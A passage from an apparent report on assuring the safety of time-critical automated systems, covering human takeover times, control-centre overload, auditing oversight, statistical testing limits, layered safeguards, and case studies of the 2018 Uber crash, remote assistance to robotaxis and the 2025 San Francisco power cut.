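| Working out an unfamiliar problem | 0.791, 0.5, 0.8 | 12.6 per cent | 9.4 times the median |

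An AI failure that nobody has seen before probably belongs in the last row, and its median would also be longer than 32 seconds. The estimate is also sensitive to the median, since raising it from 32 to 40 seconds increases the probability for the practised task from 0.29 to 2.0 per cent. The published example gives no source for its original 25 seconds.

The formula also uses the same curve for crews that never notice the problem and crews that notice but work too slowly. It leaves out crews that respond in time but take the wrong action. Its parameters come from nuclear crews, so applying it to drivers or dispatchers would require new measurements. It is more useful for comparing two designs than for supporting a claim that people will respond 99.7 per cent of the time.

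### When everyone asks at once

In the examples so far, each person has looked after one machine. Suppose instead that a control centre supports 1,000 vehicles or other units, each unit sends a request for help once every two hours, and a person handles each request in 30 seconds. The centre receives 500 requests an hour, which take 15,000 seconds of work, so about 4.2 people are busy on average.

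Four people would fall steadily further behind. With five, a standard queueing formula for requests that arrive independently gives an average wait of about 22 seconds, with 62 per cent of requests having to wait. With ten, only about 1 per cent have to wait, but a manager might well consider the centre overstaffed.

If a power cut or a software fault made all 1,000 units request help at once, ten people would need 50 minutes to clear the 30,000 seconds of work. They would need about 86 minutes if other requests kept arriving at the usual rate. If each unit needed an answer within two minutes, the ten people could help only 40 units, and the centre would need 250 people to help them all.

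This is a common-cause failure of both the machines and their oversight. The average workload does not reflect this risk because it is calculated as if units get into trouble independently. Thirty seconds per case is also optimistic during an emergency, when operators first have to work out what has happened.

Few organisations will pay 250 people to wait for a rare event, but they can reduce the peak in requests. If 900 of the 1,000 requests have the same cause and one decision can safely cover them all, ten people can clear the other 100 in 5 minutes. Software can put the requests with the nearest deadlines first, and the operator can limit how many units work in one area or receive an update on the same day. The centre should then have enough staff for the largest remaining peak, or let fewer units operate.

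### Design choices and their evidence

Earlier warnings help most when the present warning leaves almost no time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two real cars that requested a takeover about half a second before they left the lane, which is less than the shortest average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis. But Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve when drivers have more time than they need, then worsen when the notice is unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. They suggest predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer, though the best size for the buffer is still uncertain.

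Too many alarms can be as bad as none. Before an explosion at the Milford Haven oil refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in under 11 minutes, or one every 2.3 seconds. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the plant had given most of its alarms high priority, so the ranking didn't help the operators find the important ones. Designers can combine alarms that share a cause, remove those that require no action, and rank the rest by how soon someone must act and how much harm a delay would do.

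The evidence for showing the time left is weaker. Drivers who saw the 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds on average, which suggests that they used the time, but the experiment doesn't show that the display improved their driving. A useful display would probably show the deadline for each remedy as well as when the damage will occur. For the overloaded power line, it would show separate deadlines for the power station and the switches.

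Displays can also draw attention to what the machine has missed. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Awareness to Intent*, using 48 drivers in a simulator where the automation missed hazards without warning. Some drivers saw boxes on the windscreen around every object the car had detected, so they could tell that the car had missed a pedestrian if there was no box. These boxes improved the drivers' awareness most, and the analysis suggests that better awareness led to better takeovers. Showing the car's planned path increased trust more, but that is a doubtful benefit when the car has missed a hazard.

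Every request also needs a default in case nobody answers. Even at the 0.29 per cent rate from the reactor example, about 3 requests in 1,000 would go unanswered, and at 12.6 per cent, 126 would. Engineers should therefore test the default as thoroughly as normal operation. They also need to test it with many units at once, because 1,000 cars that stop at the kerb together may block ambulances, even though a single stopped car does little harm.

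Practice makes people faster, as the one-second gain at the second takeover shows, so experiments with repeated takeovers overstate how fast people are in real use. Each participant in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) went through nine takeovers, while a driver with a reliable car may not have one for months. People also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Airports counter this by inserting artificial threats into the images that screeners see, and control rooms can do the same with simulated failures.

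### Telling oversight from rubber-stamping

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An auditor can test this, but not from approval records alone, because they show only that someone pressed a button.

The number of rejections is a poor measure of how well an operator catches errors. Suppose software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong, and the operator rejects 10. If all 10 were wrong, the operator has stopped half the errors. An operator who rejected 10 at random would stop only 0.2 errors on average, with the same number of rejections. The auditor has to find out which proposals were wrong and compare how often the operator rejected those with how often the operator rejected good ones. If the two rates are the same, the operator is doing no better than rejecting proposals at random.

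Real errors may be too rare for this comparison, so the auditor can plant some and block them from reaching the equipment. If operators catch all 60 planted errors, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than about 5 per cent of errors of that kind. The planted errors also have to be rare, or they will make the operators unusually alert. If one in every hundred proposals contained a planted error, the test would need 6,000 proposals.

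Measuring review times can expose rubber-stamping more quickly. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. In the control centre described above, ten people who cleared all 1,000 requests in five minutes would have spent 3 seconds on each, when a review takes 30. Unless they had grouped the requests, they could not have examined them properly.

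An auditor should also check that operators can act on their judgement. The auditor can run an unannounced drill on a busy shift, measure the time from the first alarm until the equipment responds, and compare it with the deadline for deciding. Interviews and personnel records may show whether managers punish operators for delays or unnecessary stops, which would discourage intervention.

Operators who fail these tests may be doing as well as anyone could with the time and information they have. In that case retraining won't help, and the designer has to give them more of both or divide the decision differently between the machine and people.

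## Building and keeping up the evidence for safety

Somebody has to decide whether a system with guards, backups and trained operators is safe enough to go into service, and later whether it is still safe enough. Both decisions require a measurable target and evidence that the system meets it. Suppose the target for a driverless car is fewer than one fatal failure in 100 million hours. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is fewer than one in 3 billion miles. Bloomfield and Rushby put the American rate at a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, so the car would have to be about 30 times safer than today's traffic. They think the public may demand that it be 100 or even 1,000 times safer.

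### Why testing is not enough

If failures occur randomly at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is *e*^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/*n*. To show fewer than one failure in 100 million hours, they need 300 million hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 cars running day and night 34 years. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 474 million hours, or 54 years.

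For equipment that acts only on demand, such as an emergency brake, engineers count demands instead of hours. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) first assumes that every failure probability is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. After *n* demands with *f* failures, the estimated failure probability is (*f* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is above zero even when there are no failures. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the estimate is about 1 in 10,000, with a 95 per cent upper bound of 3 in 10,000.

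These calculations assume that nothing changes. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) says constant-rate models apply only when the vehicle stays the same and its conditions are statistically unchanging. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) says software updates and changing surroundings may break this assumption. If a company updates its 1,000 cars every month, each version runs for only 730,000 hours. That is enough to show a rate below one failure in about 243,000 hours, 400 times short of the target.

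Researchers disagree about how far an older record can count as evidence of safety. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes using data from earlier versions of a learned component as probably infeasible, because nobody can explain well enough how the component works. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) covers changes in conditions, such as a new season in the same city, rather than changes in software. Its method lets the older record count, and so reduces the new evidence needed, if an assessor has good reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse than the old. The safety argument then depends heavily on that belief. To apply a summer's driving record to winter, an assessor would have to explain why ice and low sun don't make failures more likely, which the summer record can't show.

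Aircraft makers avoid centuries of testing by combining tests with a detailed understanding of the design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, *n* hours without a failure give about an even chance of another *n* if nothing else is known. If engineers are already 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults, the same record makes another 10*n* hours without failure likely. A company could test for 10,000 hours, run a few units for 100,000, and use their record to justify a larger fleet, a method called *bootstrapping*. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that it exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but answer that the early risk is still tolerable.

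For AI, the harder problem is justifying the 95 per cent, because engineers can't yet examine a learned component closely enough to do so. Bootstrapping therefore suits a conventional guard better than the neural network it guards.

### Rare situations, drift and adaptation

The rare situations that open systems encounter often have a *heavy-tailed* distribution, meaning that each kind is very rare but all the kinds together are common enough to matter. Bloomfield and Rushby note that difficult cases don't seem to become rarer as engineers consider more of them.

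Suppose two hypothetical systems each fail once in 10,000 hours. In the first, ten kinds of situation cause all the failures, and each kind occurs once in 100,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 units running continuously would meet each kind about every four days, so engineers could fix all ten within the first year. In the second, 10,000 kinds of situation cause the failures, and each occurs once in 100 million hours. The same fleet would meet only about 840 of them in a year. Even if engineers fixed all 840 without introducing new faults, the failure rate would fall by only about 8 per cent.

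The mix of situations a system faces also changes over time. The National Academies explain that machine learning tends to achieve a low overall error rate by performing worse on rare cases. Suppose an image classifier is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time in clear weather and 5 per cent of the time in fog. When 1 per cent of its images show fog, its overall error rate is 0.15 per cent. In a month when 10 per cent show fog, the rate rises to 0.59 per cent, about four times as high, although the software hasn't changed. Small changes can matter too. The National Academies describe an AI system that beat the Swiss drone-racing champion by half a second, but human champions easily outperformed it after the track changed slightly.

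People and other machines also adapt to the system. Pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always stop may step out in front of them more often, and traders may find patterns in a rival program's orders and exploit them. Test results collected before they adapted would then overstate the system's safety. Attackers deliberately look for failures. Small stickers can make an image classifier misread a traffic sign, and the error rate on ordinary signs is a poor guide to how often such an attack will work.

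### Counting late answers as failures

A test of a time-critical system should count an answer as correct only if it takes effect in time. Suppose software gives a wrong answer once in 100,000 decisions and a late one once in 10,000. It fails about 11 times in 100,000 decisions, and eliminating every wrong answer would reduce this only to 10. Testers who feed the software recorded images one at a time and wait for each answer will find only the wrong answers.

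Tests also need realistic loads, because competing programs can delay the answers. Delays can also grow the longer a system runs. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that statistical tests are valid only if engineers have ruled out time-dependent effects, including data gradually accumulating inside a system. If testers restart the computer each morning, they will miss a slowdown that appears only after three weeks of continuous running.

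Computers may also be most heavily loaded when the decisions matter most. When a storm damages several power lines, the control room's computers receive far more alarms and measurements than usual, and the time to act is short. Tests on an average day's data would miss this combination.

### Adding up layers of protection

Guards and backups can reduce the amount of testing needed if engineers can multiply their failure rates. Two safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 demands would then fail together once in 100 million demands, and 30,000 demands without a failure are enough to support the claimed rate for one safeguard.

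The multiplication is valid only if they fail independently. Suppose 1 per cent of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats both:

*shared failures: 0.01 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a million*

*coincidences: (0.99 × 1/10,000)² = about 1 in 100 million*

The total probability of joint failure is about one in a million, a hundred times the simple product. Making the rest of each safeguard ten times more reliable would hardly change this total, because almost all the joint failures come from the shared cause.

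Such common-cause failures can come from a shared sensor, power supply, clock or software update, or from designers who misunderstood the same requirement. But two safeguards can fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose both work perfectly except in the hardest 1 per cent of situations, where each fails once in 100 demands. Each still fails once in 10,000 demands overall. If they fail independently in hard situations, both fail in one of every 10,000 hard situations, which is again one in a million demands overall.

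Engineers can test whether the two safeguards fail independently by collecting cases that defeated the first and replaying them to the second. The first safeguard fails once in 10,000 demands. If the second handles 300 of the collected cases without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 such cases, which supports a joint failure rate of one in a million demands. To support a rate of one in 100 million, they would need 30,000 cases and would have to record 300 million demands to collect them. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise conclude that engineers can gain modest confidence in independence but that no feasible test can establish it.

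They still recommend layers. Nuclear power stations usually have a control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system. The shutdown system alone meets the safety target. The limitation system makes shutdowns rarer, which is useful even if nobody can reliably quantify it.

### Evidence before the AI has authority

The first evidence comes from hazard analysis. One established method, HAZOP, uses guidewords. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of asking what might happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. The list for a time-critical system should include more timing faults.

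| Timing fault | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Late | A brake command arrives after the last point at which the car could stop | Start the backup at a fixed time |
| Absent | A grid controller's message never arrives | Give every device a safe default |
| Early | A relay disconnects a large area before a nearer breaker can isolate the fault | Set a minimum delay |
| Stale | A program treats a one-second-old position as current | Check the sensor's time stamp |
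| Out of order | An old "continue" replaces a newer "stop" | Number the messages |

Hazard analysis can expose a dangerous design before anyone builds it, but it may miss some hazards. The National Academies suggest having several teams write requirements independently and comparing the results. Agreement is encouraging, but teams with the same training may overlook the same hazard.

Engineers next run simulations with injected delay, slowing down each stage until the system fails, and compare the result with the time budget. The car in the earlier braking example had a reserve of 0.45 seconds, so it should still stop in time with an extra delay of 0.4 seconds but hit the obstacle with 0.5. If it hits the obstacle with only 0.3, the budget has left something out. Engineers should also vary the delay at random, drop messages and force the backup to take over under the heaviest load.

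The software should run on the real computer while the simulated world keeps moving. Some simulators pause the world until the software answers, which hides every late answer. Even a good simulation includes only the behaviour its makers thought of. A simulation can show that a design fails and roughly how much delay the design tolerates, but not how often it will fail in use.

After simulation, the AI can run in *shadow mode*, where it receives live data and makes decisions while a person or an older system stays in control. This tests the AI under real loads and on situations that nobody chose in advance, without letting its mistakes cause harm. Shadow mode doesn't test the brakes or switches the AI would use, or how people would react to its actions.

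It is also difficult to judge the AI's decisions when it runs in the background. If the human driver braked where the AI would have continued, nobody saw what continuing would have led to. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a related problem with a monitor that does have authority to intervene. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the answer depends on their model of how other road users would have behaved. When the AI runs in the background, the human driver also keeps correcting the car's position, so the AI never has to recover from its own earlier mistakes.

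Salako and Muhammad calculate that coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. In one of their examples, a monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, two of them needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarse log might show only four failures, without separating the two kinds. The number of decisions can also be misleading. At one every 50 milliseconds, 50,000 decisions cover only about 42 minutes, and consecutive ones concern nearly the same scene.

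### Release and widening

The AI should first be given control in a narrow operating domain, such as one route in daylight or a single substation. This initial deployment is the first test of the whole system, from the sensor to the brakes, among people who react to it. Twenty shuttles that each run ten hours a day accumulate 73,000 operating hours in a year. If none fails seriously, their operator can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious failures in those conditions is below one per 24,000 hours or so. The record does not support a similar estimate for operation at night, in snow or in another town.

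A narrow domain also helps only if the system can detect when it is leaving that domain. A clock and a position sensor can enforce limits on time of day and route. But the National Academies warn that if the system needs a neural network to recognise fog, the check on the domain will also make errors.

The operator should write down the criteria for widening the domain before seeing the results. They might require 50,000 hours without a serious failure, no late command from the guard, an explanation for every emergency stop and a successful drill with the human operators. Otherwise, managers under pressure can wait for a good month and use it to justify expanding. Each new condition needs its own record, since 50,000 hours in dry weather are little evidence of safety in rain. The criteria should also cover when to narrow the domain again.

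Meeting them shows that the previous stage went well enough to justify limited new exposure. It doesn't prove that the next stage is safe, so the operator still needs a reason to expect similar performance in the wider domain.

### Safety performance indicators

Serious accidents should be too rare to serve as a timely warning, so engineers also monitor smaller problems. A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the assurance case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) traces the concept to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) recommends using such indicators to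 check whether the assumptions behind a safety case still hold.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should stay at least one metre from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty. If the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably deficient. The frequency of these violations is a *leading* indicator because it can warn of trouble before an accident, whereas an accident rate is a *lagging* indicator.

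Suppose the case allows one such violation per 1,000 hours, and 100 cars each drive ten hours a day. The operator should see about 30 violations a month. If it sees 60, the excess is very unlikely to be due to chance. The same fleet would take 274 years, on average, to encounter an event that occurs once in 100 million hours.

Useful timing indicators include the age of the data when the brakes or switches act on it, the smallest remaining reserve each day, and the number of times the backup has taken over. The operator should record these indicators at the equipment, because a log of when the software finished leaves out any later delay.

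Indicators detect only problems that somebody decided to measure, and they may depend on the system they are checking. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian won't record passing too close to her, so the operator also needs outside evidence, such as roadside cameras, complaints and reviews of a random sample of recordings. The National Academies want an independent body to analyse incidents, including near misses, and want manufacturers to fix the known causes in systems already in use.

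### Re-approval after an update

An update can invalidate some of the evidence and leave the rest intact. If engineers retrain a neural network, the brake tests are still valid, but earlier measurements of the network's error rates and timing are not. The National Academies warn that small changes to training data, model parameters or the surrounding system can have very large effects. Engineers should therefore repeat the simulations, replay past failures and run the new version in the background beside the old one. Replaying past failures shows whether the old problems are fixed, but it can't rule out new ones.

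Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that much of this work is avoidable where a separate, proven safety function already exists. They treat the AI as a black box in the safety argument, so it can change and even keep learning in operation. This is true only if the safety function can cope with any AI. If the safety function misses 1 mistake in 1,000 and a new AI makes ten times as many mistakes, ten times as many get through. An operator whose safety figure depends on how rarely the safety function has to act should therefore monitor that rate after every update.

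An update can also make many units fail together, since it can put the same fault into 1,000 of them overnight. Installing it on ten units first limits the damage, provided the operator can quickly restore the old version. An urgent security fix may leave no time for this, so the operator can agree temporary limits in advance, such as a lower speed while the new version builds up an operating record.

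### A short assurance case

A hypothetical shuttle bus illustrates how these kinds of evidence fit together. An AI drives it along one campus road at up to 30 km/h, in daylight and when there is no snow. A guard with its own laser scanner brakes if anything solid comes within 12 metres of the shuttle's path. The top claim is that the shuttle has at most one collision in a million hours with a person or object that was at least 12 metres away when it came into view.

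| Claim | Evidence | Sign that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The AI needs the guard at most once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours on the road with a safety driver and no such case | More guard interventions than this |
| The guard orders braking within 0.15 seconds | A calculated worst case, and tests with injected delay | Any slower response |
| The shuttle then stops within 9 metres | Brake tests, fully loaded on a wet road | A longer stop in the weekly test |
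| The guard misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000 | 3,000 staged obstacles with no misses | A miss in the recordings |
| The AI cannot delay or block the guard | Separate computer, scanner and power supply | A missed cycle or restart |
| The software and conditions are the ones that engineers tested | Version records, clock, position and weather checks | Any operation outside the limits |

At 30 km/h, the shuttle travels 1.25 metres in 0.15 seconds, so the claims about timing and braking leave 1.75 metres to spare. One demand on the guard per 1,000 hours and one miss per 1,000 demands give one failure per million hours. Each of these two rates has 95 per cent confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90 per cent.

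Bloomfield and Rushby want people to attack assurance cases deliberately, and a critic would probably start with the multiplication of the two failure rates. The guard has to act when the AI has already failed, and those situations are likely to be harder than the staged ones. Suppose 10 per cent of the AI's failures happen in heavy spray, where the scanner misses half of all obstacles. The guard then misses at least 5 per cent of the real demands, and the shuttle hits something about once in 20,000 hours, 50 times the rate claimed in the case. The operator could keep the shuttle out of heavy rain or stage the obstacles in spray.

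The critic could also ask about people who step out less than 12 metres ahead. The top claim leaves out these cases, although they may well be the greatest danger on a campus. When the shuttle is travelling at 30 km/h, the guard can't save someone who appears 5 metres ahead. At 15 km/h, with the same braking and delays, the shuttle needs about 2.9 metres to stop. A lower speed beside parked vehicles and doorways would let the operator extend the claim to many of these people.

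The case also doesn't cover the passengers, though a hard stop may throw a standing passenger to the floor. Testing the guard's speed would not reveal this, because the guard would be working as designed. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accidents have come from software that failed to meet its requirements. They trace the failures to mistakes in the requirements. The shuttle's operator could require passengers to sit, or have the shuttle brake more gently from further away.

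After these changes, the case would cover fewer conditions and more kinds of harm. It would also need new tests, since gentler braking and a different speed both alter the calculation.

### How much to rely on the learned component

The shuttle case relies on the AI for a factor of only 1,000, and the guard must supply the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby favour this kind of design and want to minimise trust in the AI. Winther and Fredriksen agree, and add that requiring the AI itself to be safe restricts what it can do. They suggest that a car could follow a cable in the road to keep its lane, and use radar or lidar with simple rules to avoid collisions. These methods are easier to assure, but few roads have a cable, and simple collision rules, like other crude guards, have problems with false alarms and limited coverage.

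Others want to assure the learned component itself. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) propose measuring how often a network is wrong, with each possible input weighted by how often it occurs in use. They would then combine the figures for individual components into a statistical guarantee for the whole system. They acknowledge that existing methods don't achieve provable guarantees, and that a perfect neural network seems unlikely because failures are so easy to find. Their measure depends on how often each situation occurs, which is hard to establish in an open world and may change.

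The National Academies' 2025 report takes a position between these. It says that existing machine-learning methods can't reach the usual safety targets by themselves, so designers have to add safeguards around them. But it also calls for redesigned components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating domain and reliably estimate their own uncertainty. According to the report, engineers can't check some of the necessary assumptions before deployment, especially whether the system will recognise things it has never seen, and methods for evaluating AI in operation are also poorly developed.

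Which approach is practical depends largely on the hazard. If conventional equipment can detect it, as with a solid object or an overloaded power line, an operator can rely mainly on that equipment. Conventional equipment can't interpret a police officer's hand signal, so the operator can claim only the reliability shown in tests of the learned perception system. That might be one error in a few thousand signals, and the operator has to decide whether it is good enough for that road.

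## Automated driving

A driverless taxi needs decisions on several time scales, from different sources.

| Time available | Decision | Who or what decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tens of milliseconds | Correcting the steering, starting to brake for a sudden obstacle | Driving software, sometimes with separate emergency braking | The car drifts or hits the obstacle |
| A few seconds | Changing lanes, giving way, turning | Driving software | The car keeps to its lane or waits |
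| About 10 seconds | Handing over control or pulling over | The driver, in cars that still need one; otherwise the software | The car stops by itself, possibly in its lane |
| Seconds to minutes | Resolving a scene the software can't interpret | The software, with advice from a remote worker | The car stays where it is |
| Minutes | Taking a fleet off the road | The operating company or a public authority | More cars drive into the trouble |

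Some automated cars need a person in the driver's seat, who may read or watch a film on the motorway but has to take over when the car alerts them. Driverless taxis have to reach a safe stop without anyone in that seat to take over.

For the fastest decisions, near the top of the table, failing to make a decision in time can kill someone within a second or two. For the slower ones further down, it usually leaves a car standing still, which is tolerable for one car on a quiet street but not for hundreds in the same city. The Uber crash of 2018 was a failure in the fast decisions, while San Francisco's power cut of December 2025 caused trouble with the slow ones.

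### The Uber crash, second by second

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the Arizona crash from the car's records. The car, a modified Volvo, was on its second lap of a test route at night, with one operator in the driver's seat. The pedestrian was crossing outside a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
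| 5.6 | Vehicle | Clear of the car | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
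| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around her; holds back braking for a second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Operator turns the wheel at 39 mph |

Uber's software predicted where an object would go from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever the type changed, it discarded the earlier positions. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and that an unknown object would stay put. A simpler program that ignored the pedestrian's type and projected her path from her earlier positions would probably have done better. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its type changes. According to Fortune (2019), the company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than 4 seconds before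 the impact.

Uber's braking rules caused the next failure. Engineers had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could increase at 5 m/s² per second. At 20 m/s (about 45 mph), a car that obeys both limits needs about 42 metres to stop, so it has to start braking 2.1 seconds before it would reach the obstacle. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, to check that the hazard was real and to give the operator a chance to take over, but it didn't alert her. After that second, it was programmed to brake as hard as the limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. It couldn't, so the software planned a gentle slowdown.

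Uber introduced the one-second delay because it feared false alarms. Other vehicles had run into the back of its test cars 25 times in about 18 months, though the NTSB does not attribute those crashes to false alarms. But the rule prevented braking that could have reduced the harm. Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. A rough calculation, allowing 0.2 seconds for the brakes to take effect, suggests that braking this hard from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the collision speed from 39 mph to 14 mph. Uber's later software brakes as hard as it is permitted to, even when it can't avoid the crash.

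Volvo's emergency braking could have served as a guard, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors. Volvo had designed the system to detect pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, about as fast as the car was going. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving.

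The operator was supposed to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact, just before the radar first detected the pedestrian, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

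It also blamed the company's supervision. Uber had cut its crews from two operators to one less than five months before the crash, and managers rarely checked the recordings from the cameras inside the cars. They had months to find out how operators behaved, far longer than anyone had to react that night. Uber later restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

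### Advice from a distance

A safety driver is an unreliable supervisor but can drive the car away when its software is stuck. Companies that remove the driver partly make up for this with *remote assistance*. When the software can't interpret a scene, it requests advice from a person in an operations centre, then determines whether to follow it. In *remote driving*, the person steers and brakes the car over a mobile network.

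Delay matters much more in remote driving than in remote advice because the driver is part of the feedback loop. If the picture reaches the driver 300 milliseconds late, a car at 45 mph has moved 6 metres. An adviser can take longer, provided the car has stopped or can continue safely while it waits.

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote workers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its workers can only advise. If nobody answers, the lorry makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway. Motional described a car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends its proposed plan to a remote worker. The worker can approve the plan or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get past a blocked area.

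*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is based on the companies' answers and later correspondence. The companies differed on both network delay and remote driving.

| Company | One-way network delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds; 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it | No |
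| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | No |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Median of 150 milliseconds for US centres, 250 for those abroad | No, but a tool can move a stopped car at 2 mph |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst | No |

Waymo's tool is for moving a stopped car from a lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, the company had used it only in training. Tesla lets a remote operator take control to avoid waiting for someone to come and move the car, but only when the car is stationary or almost stationary.

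The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers long network delays dangerous because an adviser may be looking at an outdated scene. It particularly criticises Waymo's use of workers in the Philippines, where the delay is 100 milliseconds longer. But for advice, this difference is small compared with the time a person needs to read the request and answer it. Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average, but doesn't give a number. A pedestrian can step into the road in that time wherever the adviser is, so the car has to check its surroundings again before it acts.

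All seven companies told the senator that their software would reject dangerous advice, but his office cites an NTSB investigation that casts doubt on this. In that case, a remote worker gave a Waymo car incorrect information, and the car then illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. A car can check whether a suggested path is clear of obstacles, but it is harder for it to reject a wrong answer to a question it couldn't resolve, such as whether the law allows it to pass.

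Staffing also limits how quickly a worker can answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time. Waymo then had more than 3,000 cars, or about 43 per agent. That ratio can work because the agents don't watch the cars continuously and, by Waymo's account, the software resolves most questions before anyone replies. A US team handles collisions and other complicated cases.

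None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars request remote assistance. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent, but that doesn't show whether the total number of interactions has fallen. Without the totals, outsiders can't calculate how many remote workers a fleet needs on an ordinary day, or how close it is to having too few.

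### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights failed across much of the city. Videos showed Waymo cars stopped at unlit traffic lights or in the middle of junctions, with other drivers swerving around them. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reported that at least one city official said the cars had impeded emergency vehicles.

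Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks a remote worker for confirmation first. Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

As in the earlier control-centre example, one event caused many cars to send the same query at once. It also slowed the traffic around them, and a car that had received an answer might need another at a dark traffic signal a few streets later.

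City officials asked people to stay home and leave the streets to emergency crews. Waymo then paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. This was the slowest decision in the opening table, and the company made it after its cars had contributed to the gridlock.

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for emergency crews. The first change lets the cars make some decisions within limits set in advance instead of waiting for approval. This removes much of the queue, but it also removes a check that Waymo introduced as a precaution. Waymo hasn't published how often these confirmations corrected a mistake, so nobody outside the company can tell how much protection the cars have lost.

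Even with quicker crossings, one event can still stop many cars. An earthquake could block roads and damage the mobile network as well as the traffic lights, which would limit the use of advance information about the power cut. In *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025), a Reuters article, the safety researchers Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings called for extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

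### What the safety record covers

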